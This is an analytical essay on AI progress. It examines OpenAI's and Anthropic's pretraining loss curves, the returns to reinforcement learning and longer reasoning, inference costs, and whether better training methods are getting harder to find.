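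OpenAI's own figures also raise doubts. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a page of notes on the forum LessWrong, discusses an OpenAI report on how its researchers use AI. Their use of coding tools had grown by about 900% since July, and lines of code per person had risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Growth since July cannot have caused a break in February. It could have helped to keep the loss falling afterwards, although the levelling off in experiments suggests that something other than coding, perhaps compute, was limiting the research.

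gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposed a less exciting explanation and called it "the null hypothesis to beat". OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers continued to find improvements and its stock of chips continued to grow. Once the company had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply two years of ordinary human research all at once, and then use the spare compute in a few quick steps. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. The five or six months between Spud and the later model leave enough time for another large run.

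In announcing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credited "years of research and big bets across pre-training", which fits this account, though companies tend to say such things at launches. The size of the fall in loss is stronger evidence. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.23 in four years or a little more, an average of 0.05 to 0.06 a year, which is slightly slower than the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In 2026 OpenAI was roughly where it might have been without the plateau, so explaining the level it reached doesn't require a new source of progress.

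Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is also partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the set of test code is small. Since every model had to predict the same code, a small sample is more likely to shift the whole curve than to change its shape. A more serious problem is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures do not correct for this. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and a model with GPT-4's skill would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. A real improvement could then look like a plateau. But the change happened in 2024, so it cannot explain the fall in 2026.

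The choice of test material could distort measurements of pretraining progress. Raschka mentions deciding how much code to include in the training text as an example of the dull work that improves pretraining. A company that used more code would get a lower loss on code without any general improvement. Evidence from other companies makes this less worrying. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models with public weights and got about the same results whether he measured loss on code, web text or a mixture.

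Anthropic's losses provide an independent check. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, published them on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to Pachocki. The curve begins with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last of which has a much lower loss than the others. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had never stopped falling.

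We would expect this if OpenAI had been recovering from its own delay while some smaller change affected both companies. It counts against the whole bend being an artefact, since Anthropic used different test data. It doesn't show what the smaller change was. That could be help from AI, better chips or more spending on pretraining. Of the proposed explanations, gw's best accounts for the date and sharpness of OpenAI's break, and AI assistance is more plausible as a reason the loss kept falling afterwards.

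### When loss and capability disagree

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he warned against using it alone, mainly because it misses everything a model learns from RL. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
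| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, scored 130, 133 and 140 with hardly any change in loss. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

The table also shows that GPT-4.5 was a better model than its reputation suggests. Without training in reasoning, it scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. It disappointed people partly because o1 had already gained 15.5 points without any improvement in loss and presumably for far less money.

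Kaplan also objects to using loss as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that a company could change its training setup so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. Another objection is that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to do more RL, which Kaplan thinks may carry greater risks of misbehaviour. The first objection also matters for measuring progress. Each company tests its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

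If loss misses the gains from RL, it makes sense that capability could rise from 2023 to 2025 while OpenAI's loss stayed flat. The opposite puzzle is harder. In 2026 the loss began to fall several times faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that time. (The best ECI score rose by 20 points in the year to November 2026, which is faster than the earlier trend of 14, but METR does not see a change of slope in early 2026 to match the one in the loss.)

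On December 5, three METR researchers suggested an answer in a note, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict text and how well they use additional output tokens, for example by reasoning for longer. Neither index limits how much a model can write, so a model can score higher by using its tokens better even if its loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models have relied on these two abilities in different proportions over time. METR says the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its reports and that the explanation is only a possibility.

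The explanation is awkward because, if pretraining began to contribute much more in 2026 and the total did not speed up, either the contribution from better use of tokens shrank at about the same time or the new pretraining gains were worth less than the old ones. The second possibility is Ord's worry about practical value.

A rough calculation supports Ord's worry. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. At that rate, the fall from o3's 0.902 to 0.76 should have added about 51 points, for a score of 200. GPT-6.2 Astra, whose loss is probably close to 0.76, scores about 174 on the ECI, which like AECI puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. So even if none of the gain came from two years of better RL, each unit of reduction in loss added only about half as many points as before. The estimate depends on a single pair of models, and the gains from pretraining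 and RL may overlap instead of adding up. Still, the fall in loss seems unlikely to have added as many points as its steepness suggests.

An index of the whole industry may also hide what happens at one company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of notes, argued in late 2026 that the ECI's acceleration in 2024 was an acceleration of OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, and whichever was ahead set the trend for the frontier. OpenAI could likewise have improved its pretraining sharply in 2026 without changing the slope of the industry's best score, if Anthropic was already setting that score.

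Ivanov's study of public models indicates how much of the total progress comes from pretraining. Among reasoning models with the same loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the frontier for such models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. About half of their progress therefore came from something other than a lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' models. If it does, Pachocki is right that pretraining still matters a lot, and Kaplan is right that a loss curve leaves out half of the progress.

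### What data would decide

The most useful addition would be the training compute of each of the 13 models, which Raschka asked for. It would show how far the loss fell per tenfold increase in compute before and after 2026. OpenAI could also report the loss per character on several kinds of text, which would remove the effect of the tokenizer and most doubts about the small set of code. If the bend disappeared, Ord's suspicion would be right.

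If it remained, OpenAI could separate the effect of compute from that of methods by training small models with the 2023 and 2026 recipes, using equal compute. A large difference would point to methods, and the company's records would then show when researchers first tested each one and how much AI had helped. Most of gw's explanation depends on those dates. It would be confirmed if people had found the improvements in 2024 and 2025, while mostly 2026 ideas would favour AI assistance.

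Outsiders can watch whether the loss keeps falling at its 2026 pace. At that pace, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier pace. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks another burst of advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027. If gw is right that the company was using up a backlog of old ideas and idle chips, the fall should slow once they run out, unless the company has another backlog. If growing help from AI is the cause, the fall should not slow.

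METR's explanation of the mismatch needs a different test. Evaluators could rerun old and new models with the same strict limit on output tokens. If better use of tokens has been hiding the gains from pretraining, scores under the limit should be nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and then bend upwards in early 2026, as one would expect from the loss curve.

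## Returns to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Reasoning models gave developers two more ways to turn compute into better answers, reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning. RL makes a model's successful attempts at a problem more likely. It also trains the model to make good use of much longer reasoning, so a user can use more inference compute on a hard question and expect a better result.

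Gains from reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning arrive together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Ord tried to separate them in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that he took to be its starting point. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, then measured how far the older model fell below that trend. He attributed this gap to RL and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

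| Benchmark | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest reasoning was about 30 times as long as the older model's, so each answer cost about 30 times as much. An earlier Epoch AI analysis tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode off and attributed about half the improvement to reinforcement learning and half to longer reasoning. Even with thinking off, the model wrote about twice as much as the older one, so Ord's comparison at equal length is fairer.

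The shares still depend on how the gains are credited. The older model would probably not have gained 28 points just by writing 30 times as much, since RL made the extra length useful. Crediting those points to inference alone therefore understates the effect of training. The split is a better guide to cost, because the developer pays for the training behind the 6 points once, while the longer reasoning behind the other 28 adds to the cost of every answer.

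### How much a model can learn from one attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by Oxford AIGI, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, Ord argues that RL scales badly. He starts with how much information a model can learn from each token in pretraining. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. GPT-4 used about 100,000 different tokens, so identifying one without any context takes about 16 bits. A partly trained model can guess much of the next token from the context, and Ord puts what remains to be learned at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. Chinchilla's loss of 1.97, measured in natural logarithms, equals 2.8 bits, which is close to Ord's figure.

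In RL, a model may write thousands of tokens before a program marks its final answer as a pass or a fail. If the model succeeds with probability p, that result carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The maximum is one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. At a 10% success rate the result carries 0.47 bits, and at 1% only 0.08. Ord took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an attempt by a model of o1's generation. That gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, or about 30,000 times less than pretraining. For tasks that take a million tokens, the ratio is about three million. The cost gap is wider still, because generating tokens is much more expensive than reading them, as *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out.

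These figures are upper limits on how much a model could learn from the data, and Ord warns that they don't measure how much it does learn. Much of the information in web text is useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, while knowing whether an attempt at a task succeeded is nearly always relevant to learning that task. He adds that developers could get more than one bit from an attempt by scoring partial success.

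Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that a model can improve considerably by learning only a few bits. They froze a model with about seven billion parameters and used RL to train only 13 added numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 76% to 91%. When they trained the same 13 numbers on worked solutions instead, the score reached only 83%. Their explanation is that a worked solution mixes useful steps with irrelevant wording and the model has to learn both, whereas a reward picks out what led to success.

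Twenty-six bytes is 208 bits, which by Ord's count is what pretraining offers in about 70 tokens. Seventy tokens of text would be very unlikely to raise a mathematics score by 15 points, so a bit of reward can evidently improve a model far more than a bit of text, at least when the model already has most of the skill. That condition matters because 13 numbers can only steer abilities that pretraining has put into the other seven billion. Morris and colleagues also suspect that this family of models had seen similar problems before, but harder tests gave a similar result. With 196 trained numbers, the model kept 87% of the improvement from full training across six mathematics benchmarks.

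### The slopes in OpenAI's charts

The calculation in bits suggests that RL takes a lot of compute, but it doesn't show how quickly the returns diminish. Ord studied that using the charts OpenAI published with its first reasoning models. His longest analysis of them is in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a November 2025 version of his October essay. The o1 chart plots scores on AIME, a competition mathematics exam, against the logarithm of compute, with one panel for RL and one for inference. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so at that rate going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

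OpenAI's chart for o3 shows the same pattern. The score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, covering the training of both o1 and o3. Ord also compared finished models and found that o3, trained with about ten times as much RL as o1, needed a third as many tokens to match its performance. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of three is about half of a factor of ten, as the slopes would predict. GPT-5 had the same advantage over o3, but for that comparison Ord had to assume that OpenAI had again used ten times as much RL.

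Epoch AI replied in February 2026 with *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, which calls the RL data thin because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, the charts have few points, and scaling trends are often sensitive to details that outsiders don't know. Ord's November version answers the objection about the axes by reproducing a copy of the o1 chart with relative compute marked. But the RL curves still come from one company and one kind of exam. The comparisons between finished models are also weakened by including every other improvement between releases, as Ord had pointed out in his essay on Claude. Removing those improvements would make the returns to RL look worse, so this objection doesn't help his critics.

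Both lines must eventually flatten because exam scores are capped, but the cap doesn't explain why one line is steeper. In log-odds, which have no ceiling, scores rise by 2.8 in the inference panel and 1.4 in the RL panel, so the inference gain is still about twice the RL gain.

A more serious problem concerns the link between the slopes and the bits. Ord wrote that the poor scaling "fits with" RL's inefficiency in information. But suppose that a score rises with the logarithm of useful compute, and that RL wastes all but one part in k of what it uses:

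score = a + s × log₁₀(C/k) = (a − s × log₁₀ k) + s × log₁₀ C

A constant inefficiency lowers the whole line by a fixed amount but leaves its slope, s, unchanged. If RL were always 10,000 times less efficient than pretraining, its gains would start later, but each tenfold increase in compute would then add just as many points. The slope would be shallower only if the inefficiency grew during training.

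The compute needed per training step grows when attempts get longer. While DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, its average answer lengthened fairly steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length rises in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute rises with the square of that number, so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times the steps. A score that rises with the logarithm of the steps then rises half as steeply with the logarithm of compute. Longer attempts could therefore explain a slope half as steep as pretraining's, but the next step in Ord's argument requires a slope only a third as steep.

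### From a hundredfold to a millionfold

Ord estimated how much RL would match one step in the GPT series, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He calls the estimate an educated guess and bases it on a chain of three inferences.

| Link | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A GPT-sized step through pretraining | 100 times the compute | Approximate history of GPT-1 to GPT-4 |
| The same gain through inference | About 1,000 times | Two estimates from 2021 and 2023, one from board games |
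| RL compared with inference | Twice as many factors of ten | OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 |
| The same gain through RL | 1,000² = 1,000,000 times | Follows from the links above |

Only the comparison between RL and inference rests on measurements of reasoning models. Ord took the figure of 1,000 from work that predates those models, though later evidence roughly agrees with it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's figure is 25 times as much inference for a tenfold cut in training compute, which works out to 625 times for a hundredfold cut. Squaring 625 gives about 400,000, so the conclusion would hardly change.

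The result is much more sensitive to the slope of RL. If RL needed only 1.5 times as many factors of ten as inference, a GPT-sized step would take about 30,000 times the compute instead of a million times. If the slopes were equal, it would take 1,000 times. Epoch AI argues that the RL slope has probably improved since o3. In one published comparison, a newer training recipe gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. Doubling OpenAI's old slope would make RL scale as well as inference. The comparison used far less compute than o1 and o3 did, so it shows only that the slope can change a lot.

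More inference can substitute for RL only on some tasks. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that inference is often more efficient than RL for tasks a model can already solve with enough reasoning. But RL also lets models do tasks that earlier models could not do however long they reasoned.

Even with poor returns, RL could still be worth scaling up in 2024 and 2025 because developers started with so little of it. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* put typical reasoning training at 10^23 to 10^24 operations, compared with more than 10^26 for all the training in a large run such as xAI's Grok 3. In Ord's illustration, RL grows tenfold between o1 and o3 and raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. He estimates that by late 2025 the field had increased RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training.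 By his estimate of how RL gains compare with pretraining gains, that increase improved models about as much as moving from one GPT generation to the next.

Scaling up RL is no longer a small addition to total training compute once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a point that xAI's launch chart suggested Grok 4 had reached in July 2025. From there, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by (1 + 10)/2, or 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly ten. Ord calculates that a millionfold increase would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips in Grok 4's data centre with five new data centres of the same size and using five years of the world's electricity.

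### What other RL curves show

Other researchers published RL curves with the compute marked, both shortly before Ord's essay and after it. The largest study is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They fitted the pass rate R on unseen mathematics problems with an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

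R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-chip-hour run correctly predicted the second half.

When B is about 2, close to the value for the paper's best recipe, returns diminish abruptly. A model has made half of its gain at C_mid and 99% of it at ten times that compute, so the next tenfold increase adds almost nothing. This is much worse than a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, where each tenfold increase adds the same gain.

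The ceiling, however, depends on choices developers make. Doing one calculation at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe. Allowing attempts of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed the early gains but raised the ceiling. A larger model passed the smaller one's final score with a sixth of the RL compute. Progress in a single RL run can therefore level off while the best available result keeps rising, as in the stacked S-curve argument but on a smaller scale. Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods that look better in short runs end up worse in long ones, so a developer who tests only short runs may choose a method with a lower ceiling.

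Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Over the first 200 training steps, both fitted the scores almost perfectly and were hard to tell apart. After another 150 steps, which nearly doubled the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off as the S-curve predicted. This is a problem for anyone extrapolating from the o1 chart, including Ord, who assumed that its lines were the middle of a larger S-curve. A range of two or three factors of ten can't show where the curve will bend.

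Other studies found no ceiling within the range they tested. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the announcement of its reasoning model, Meta reported steady gains for each tenfold increase in RL steps and said that accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks outside the training set. However, Meta measured these gains against steps, not compute, and each step takes more compute as attempts get longer. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fits a power law to mathematics results from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models learned more efficiently, but their advantage shrank towards the top of that range.

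Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents on two video games for *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). They rated the agents on the Elo scale, which is used in chess and has no maximum. Each tenfold increase in compute added 224 points in one game and 241 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, this means the agent with ten times the compute outscores the other nearly 80% of the time. The trend held over a hundredfold extrapolation. Plain game scores were much harder to predict, which suggests that some of the bends in other RL curves come from how performance is measured. In one game, larger models did worse for part of the range, and Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting a scaling law in every RL environment.

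The returns to RL also depend on the model it starts from. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles, in 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Models with more pretraining scored higher after the same RL and also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. A check with a one-billion-parameter model on mathematics showed the same pattern. As the total budget grew, the best share for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million.

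If large models behave in the same way, no sensible developer would follow the plan behind Ord's millionfold figure, which scales up only RL and leaves the pretrained model fixed. A developer who scaled up both would gain more from each increase in RL as the pretrained model improved, and would need much less of either. The figure is still a fair answer to Ord's narrower question of whether RL alone could replace pretraining.

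Ord also suspected that RL's gains would be narrow. Pretraining on broad text had improved models even in areas developers weren't targeting, but RL agents had not generalised much beyond the games they mastered, as Narayanan and colleagues had also noted. Cheng and colleagues found mixed results. After RL on the same mathematics problems, the performance of models from two families changed in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. The trained model also used fewer strategies per question, 2.7 on average instead of 3.2, although about an eighth of its answers followed an approach that the original model had not produced in 16 tries. Developers can make up for narrow transfer by building RL tasks in more fields, though each new field needs its own work. Epoch AI thinks much of the effort since o3 has gone into this.

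### Paying once and paying every time

Developers pay for training once but for inference with every answer, so the cheaper choice depends on how many answers a model will give. Suppose a company spends $100 million on training and one cent per answer on inference. At Ord's exchange rate, it can get the same gain from ten times as much RL or from three times as many tokens. The table gives the full cost per answer.

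| Answers over the model's life | No change | Ten times the RL, while RL is about 1% of training | Ten times the RL, once it matches pretraining | Three times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 11 cents | 12 cents | 56 cents | 13 cents |
| 10 billion | 2 cents | 2.1 cents | 6.5 cents | 4 cents |
| 100 billion | 1.1 cents | 1.1 cents | 1.6 cents | 3.1 cents |

Cheap RL beats longer reasoning in every row. Expensive RL costs more than longer reasoning for a model with few users, but less for a very popular one. The two cost the same when the company spends 2.25 times as much on running the model as it first spent on training it. Ord notes that leading developers already spent more on running their models than on training them. So even by his numbers, a company with enough customers could have good reason to keep increasing RL after it stops being cheap, as long as it can raise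 the money in advance.

Epoch AI's main reply is that inference costs fall quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 MIT study, gives the same range for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software benchmarks. At that rate, the thirtyfold extra cost of long reasoning on MATH would disappear in one and a half to two years.

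The price falls as developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, chips improve, and models learn to reason more briefly. During RL, for example, Meta penalised Muse Spark for long reasoning. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again to score even higher. Epoch AI acknowledges that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so the true fall in price may be slower.

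Ord and Epoch AI are partly describing different things. The MIT study found that much of the recent progress on benchmarks required more expensive models, even as any given score became cheap to reach. A new ability can therefore be expensive at launch and affordable two years later. If the launch price stays the same from year to year, useful deployment advances as fast as the frontier, with a constant delay. If the launch price keeps rising, deployment falls further behind. For example, if the launch price triples every year while the price of any fixed ability falls tenfold a year, ordinary users get a year's worth of frontier progress about every year and a half, so deployment advances at about two-thirds of the frontier's speed. If the price of a fixed ability falls fivefold a year instead, deployment advances at about 60% of the frontier's speed.

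### Ord's expectation and the models of 2026

In October 2025 Ord expected "less AI progress via compute scaling than you might have thought" and saw this as a reason for longer timelines. He thought another tenfold increase in RL might produce one more jump in reasoning, but concluded that developers "may have lost the ability" to turn more compute into more intelligence. By November he had softened this slightly, allowing for one or two jumps and saying that developers "may be losing" that ability.

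Overall progress did not slow in 2026. In November, Epoch AI still estimated that training compute was growing fivefold a year, and the ECI frontier was rising at least as fast as before. But Ord's forecast was about the contribution of compute, and better methods could have hidden a decline in it. His slopes imply that this contribution should have declined. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, it can't grow much faster than total compute. A fivefold increase in RL compute improves performance only about as much as doubling the length of a model's reasoning, whereas in 2024 and 2025 RL compute grew tenfold from one model to the next.

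Unless the slopes were wrong, something must have made up the difference. Pretraining may have contributed, since OpenAI's loss began falling again in 2026 after the long stall that Ord took as his starting point. RL curves may also have become steeper. Leading companies haven't published how much RL their 2026 models received, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed. The year's results count against Ord's expectation of slower progress but don't test his estimate of the returns to RL.

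His suspicion about breadth has more support. The gains of 2026 were largest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and RL is easiest to apply. The same models did much worse on METR's open-ended tasks and Epoch AI's own research work. RL may not be the cause of this gap, because such work is also harder to specify and grade.

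## Whether better methods are getting harder to find

If extra compute contributed less to progress in 2026 than in earlier years, better methods probably contributed more. Researchers tend to discover the easy methods first, so research may have diminishing returns of its own, and progress could slow even if companies kept buying chips. Economists have a simple model of this process, which helps to distinguish ideas getting harder to find from progress slowing down.

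### A model of research effort

In the model, how much researchers improve their methods in a year depends on how much effort they put in and on how much they and others have already found. Let A be the efficiency of the best current methods, meaning how many times less compute they need than the methods of some starting date. Let K be all the research effort up to now, as a multiple of the effort up to that date. Then

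A = K^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When r is 1, doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency. When r is 2, it quadruples efficiency, and when r is 0.5, it raises efficiency by about 41%.

A team of constant size adds the same amount to K every year. That amount is a shrinking fraction of the total, so progress slows whatever the value of r. If cumulative effort grows by a fixed percentage each year, efficiency also grows by a fixed percentage, so the pace stays steady.

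*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) gives a well-known example of this. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled a little over four times, while transistor counts doubled about 20 times over the same four decades, which makes r about 5. Each doubling took more researchers than the last, so ideas did get harder to find, but the industry kept its pace by hiring, and r was still far above 1.

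The value r = 1 becomes important if AI does the research. Suppose AI systems did all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the systems' efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many of them, so they would do twice as much research each year. But the next doubling would also take more effort. Each doubling would take 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first took a year, the next three would take the following times.

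| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

With r at 0.5, cumulative effort has to quadruple for efficiency to double. The second doubling therefore takes four times as much work as the first, and a workforce that is only twice as productive needs twice as long to do it. With r at 2, the second doubling takes only 1.4 times as much work, so the same workforce finishes it in less time than the first. Each doubling would then be shorter than the last, and infinitely many would fit into three and a half years. Since that can't happen, some limit outside the model would have to end the process. People who write about AI call the case with r above 1 a software intelligence explosion.

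### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Estimating r requires knowing how fast both efficiency and cumulative effort have been growing. A review in Epoch AI's newsletter shows that the growth rate of efficiency is poorly known. The review includes two studies by Ho and colleagues, one by Scher (2025) and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), all of which mainly cover pretraining.

| Study | Efficiency gain per year | Uncertainty |
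|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct observation | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Scher | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

The reviewer, who worked on some of these estimates, guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year when later training is included, and gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

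One way to estimate how fast methods are improving is to pick a level of capability and track the least training compute needed to reach it over time. Few models have the same level of capability, so a single pair can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved that much every month, it would increase by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

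In the comments on *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a critic pointed out that one such analysis had produced rates from about 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year. The critic also thought the method mixed easy cases with harder ones, and wanted a separate figure for matching a GPT, Claude or Gemini model with less compute. Rivals can easily match Grok or Llama with much less compute, but that may be because Grok and Llama used their compute inefficiently.

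Statisticians can instead fit one formula to all the models at once. Ho and colleagues did this, but they assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. A simpler check is to compare two models trained with about the same amount of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much as GPT-3 and scored much higher on MMLU, which works out to a gain of two- to fivefold a year. That is lower than the reviewer's guess but still suggests fast progress.

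This uncertainty carries over to r. Suppose, for illustration, that cumulative research effort doubles every year. Then r is 1.6 if efficiency triples each year and 3.3 if it grows tenfold. The reviewer's range of twofold to fiftyfold puts r between 1 and 5.6, even with effort known exactly. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and they generally assume threefold progress. The reviewer thinks correcting this to tenfold would raise them several-fold, but by the arithmetic here it would roughly double them, because r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort.

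### Gains from data and scale

If methods had become ten times more efficient every year, they would have improved about a millionfold between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. The reviewer finds that hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs look, at least broadly, and offers two explanations.

Better training data may account for much of the gain. Developers now filter their text heavily and train small models on the output of large ones. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities for 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. If data is the main source of progress, spending on it should count as research effort. That spending has grown enormously, and the data supplier Surge AI alone earned more than $1 billion in a year. Leaving data spending out of K would make the returns to research look better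 than they are.

The other explanation is MIT FutureTech's finding that efficiency gains depend on scale. In its experiments, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design it replaced, at 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. At that rate, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.6. If researchers invented nothing after the transformer but increased compute fivefold a year, they would still see its measured advantage over the LSTM nearly double every year. Much of what looks like a stream of discoveries could be two old ones, the transformer and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data, becoming more valuable as compute grows.

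This result is worrying for anyone who expects AI to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips, because that source of efficiency would stop growing. It also means that estimates of r attribute to research some gains that came from compute. But the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and the 20,000-fold gain at 10^23 is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Growth in scale also can't easily explain the past year or so, when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. The reviewer thinks better data explains this more easily.

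Large experiments also show which ideas work at scale. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Other ideas work only on stronger models. Training in reasoning, for example, would probably have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2. Researchers without large computers therefore can't tell which of their ideas are good, however many they have. After weighing all this, the reviewer considered an intelligence explosion less likely than before, but still put the chance of methods improving 100,000-fold in a single year at about 15%.

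### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a small public contest, makes it easier to see how ideas run out. Since May 2024, entrants have competed to train a copy of GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model, to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset as quickly as possible. They all use the same hardware, so a shorter time means a more efficient method.

On a log-log plot of record time against record number, the points fall along a line with a slope of −0.80 until about the twelfth record and −0.53 after that. Doubling the number of records cuts the training time by 43% at the first slope and 31% at the second. The early records included large improvements such as a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters, while many later ones came from small changes to settings and code. If every record had taken the same effort, r would be 0.80 for the early records and 0.53 for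 the later ones, both below 1.

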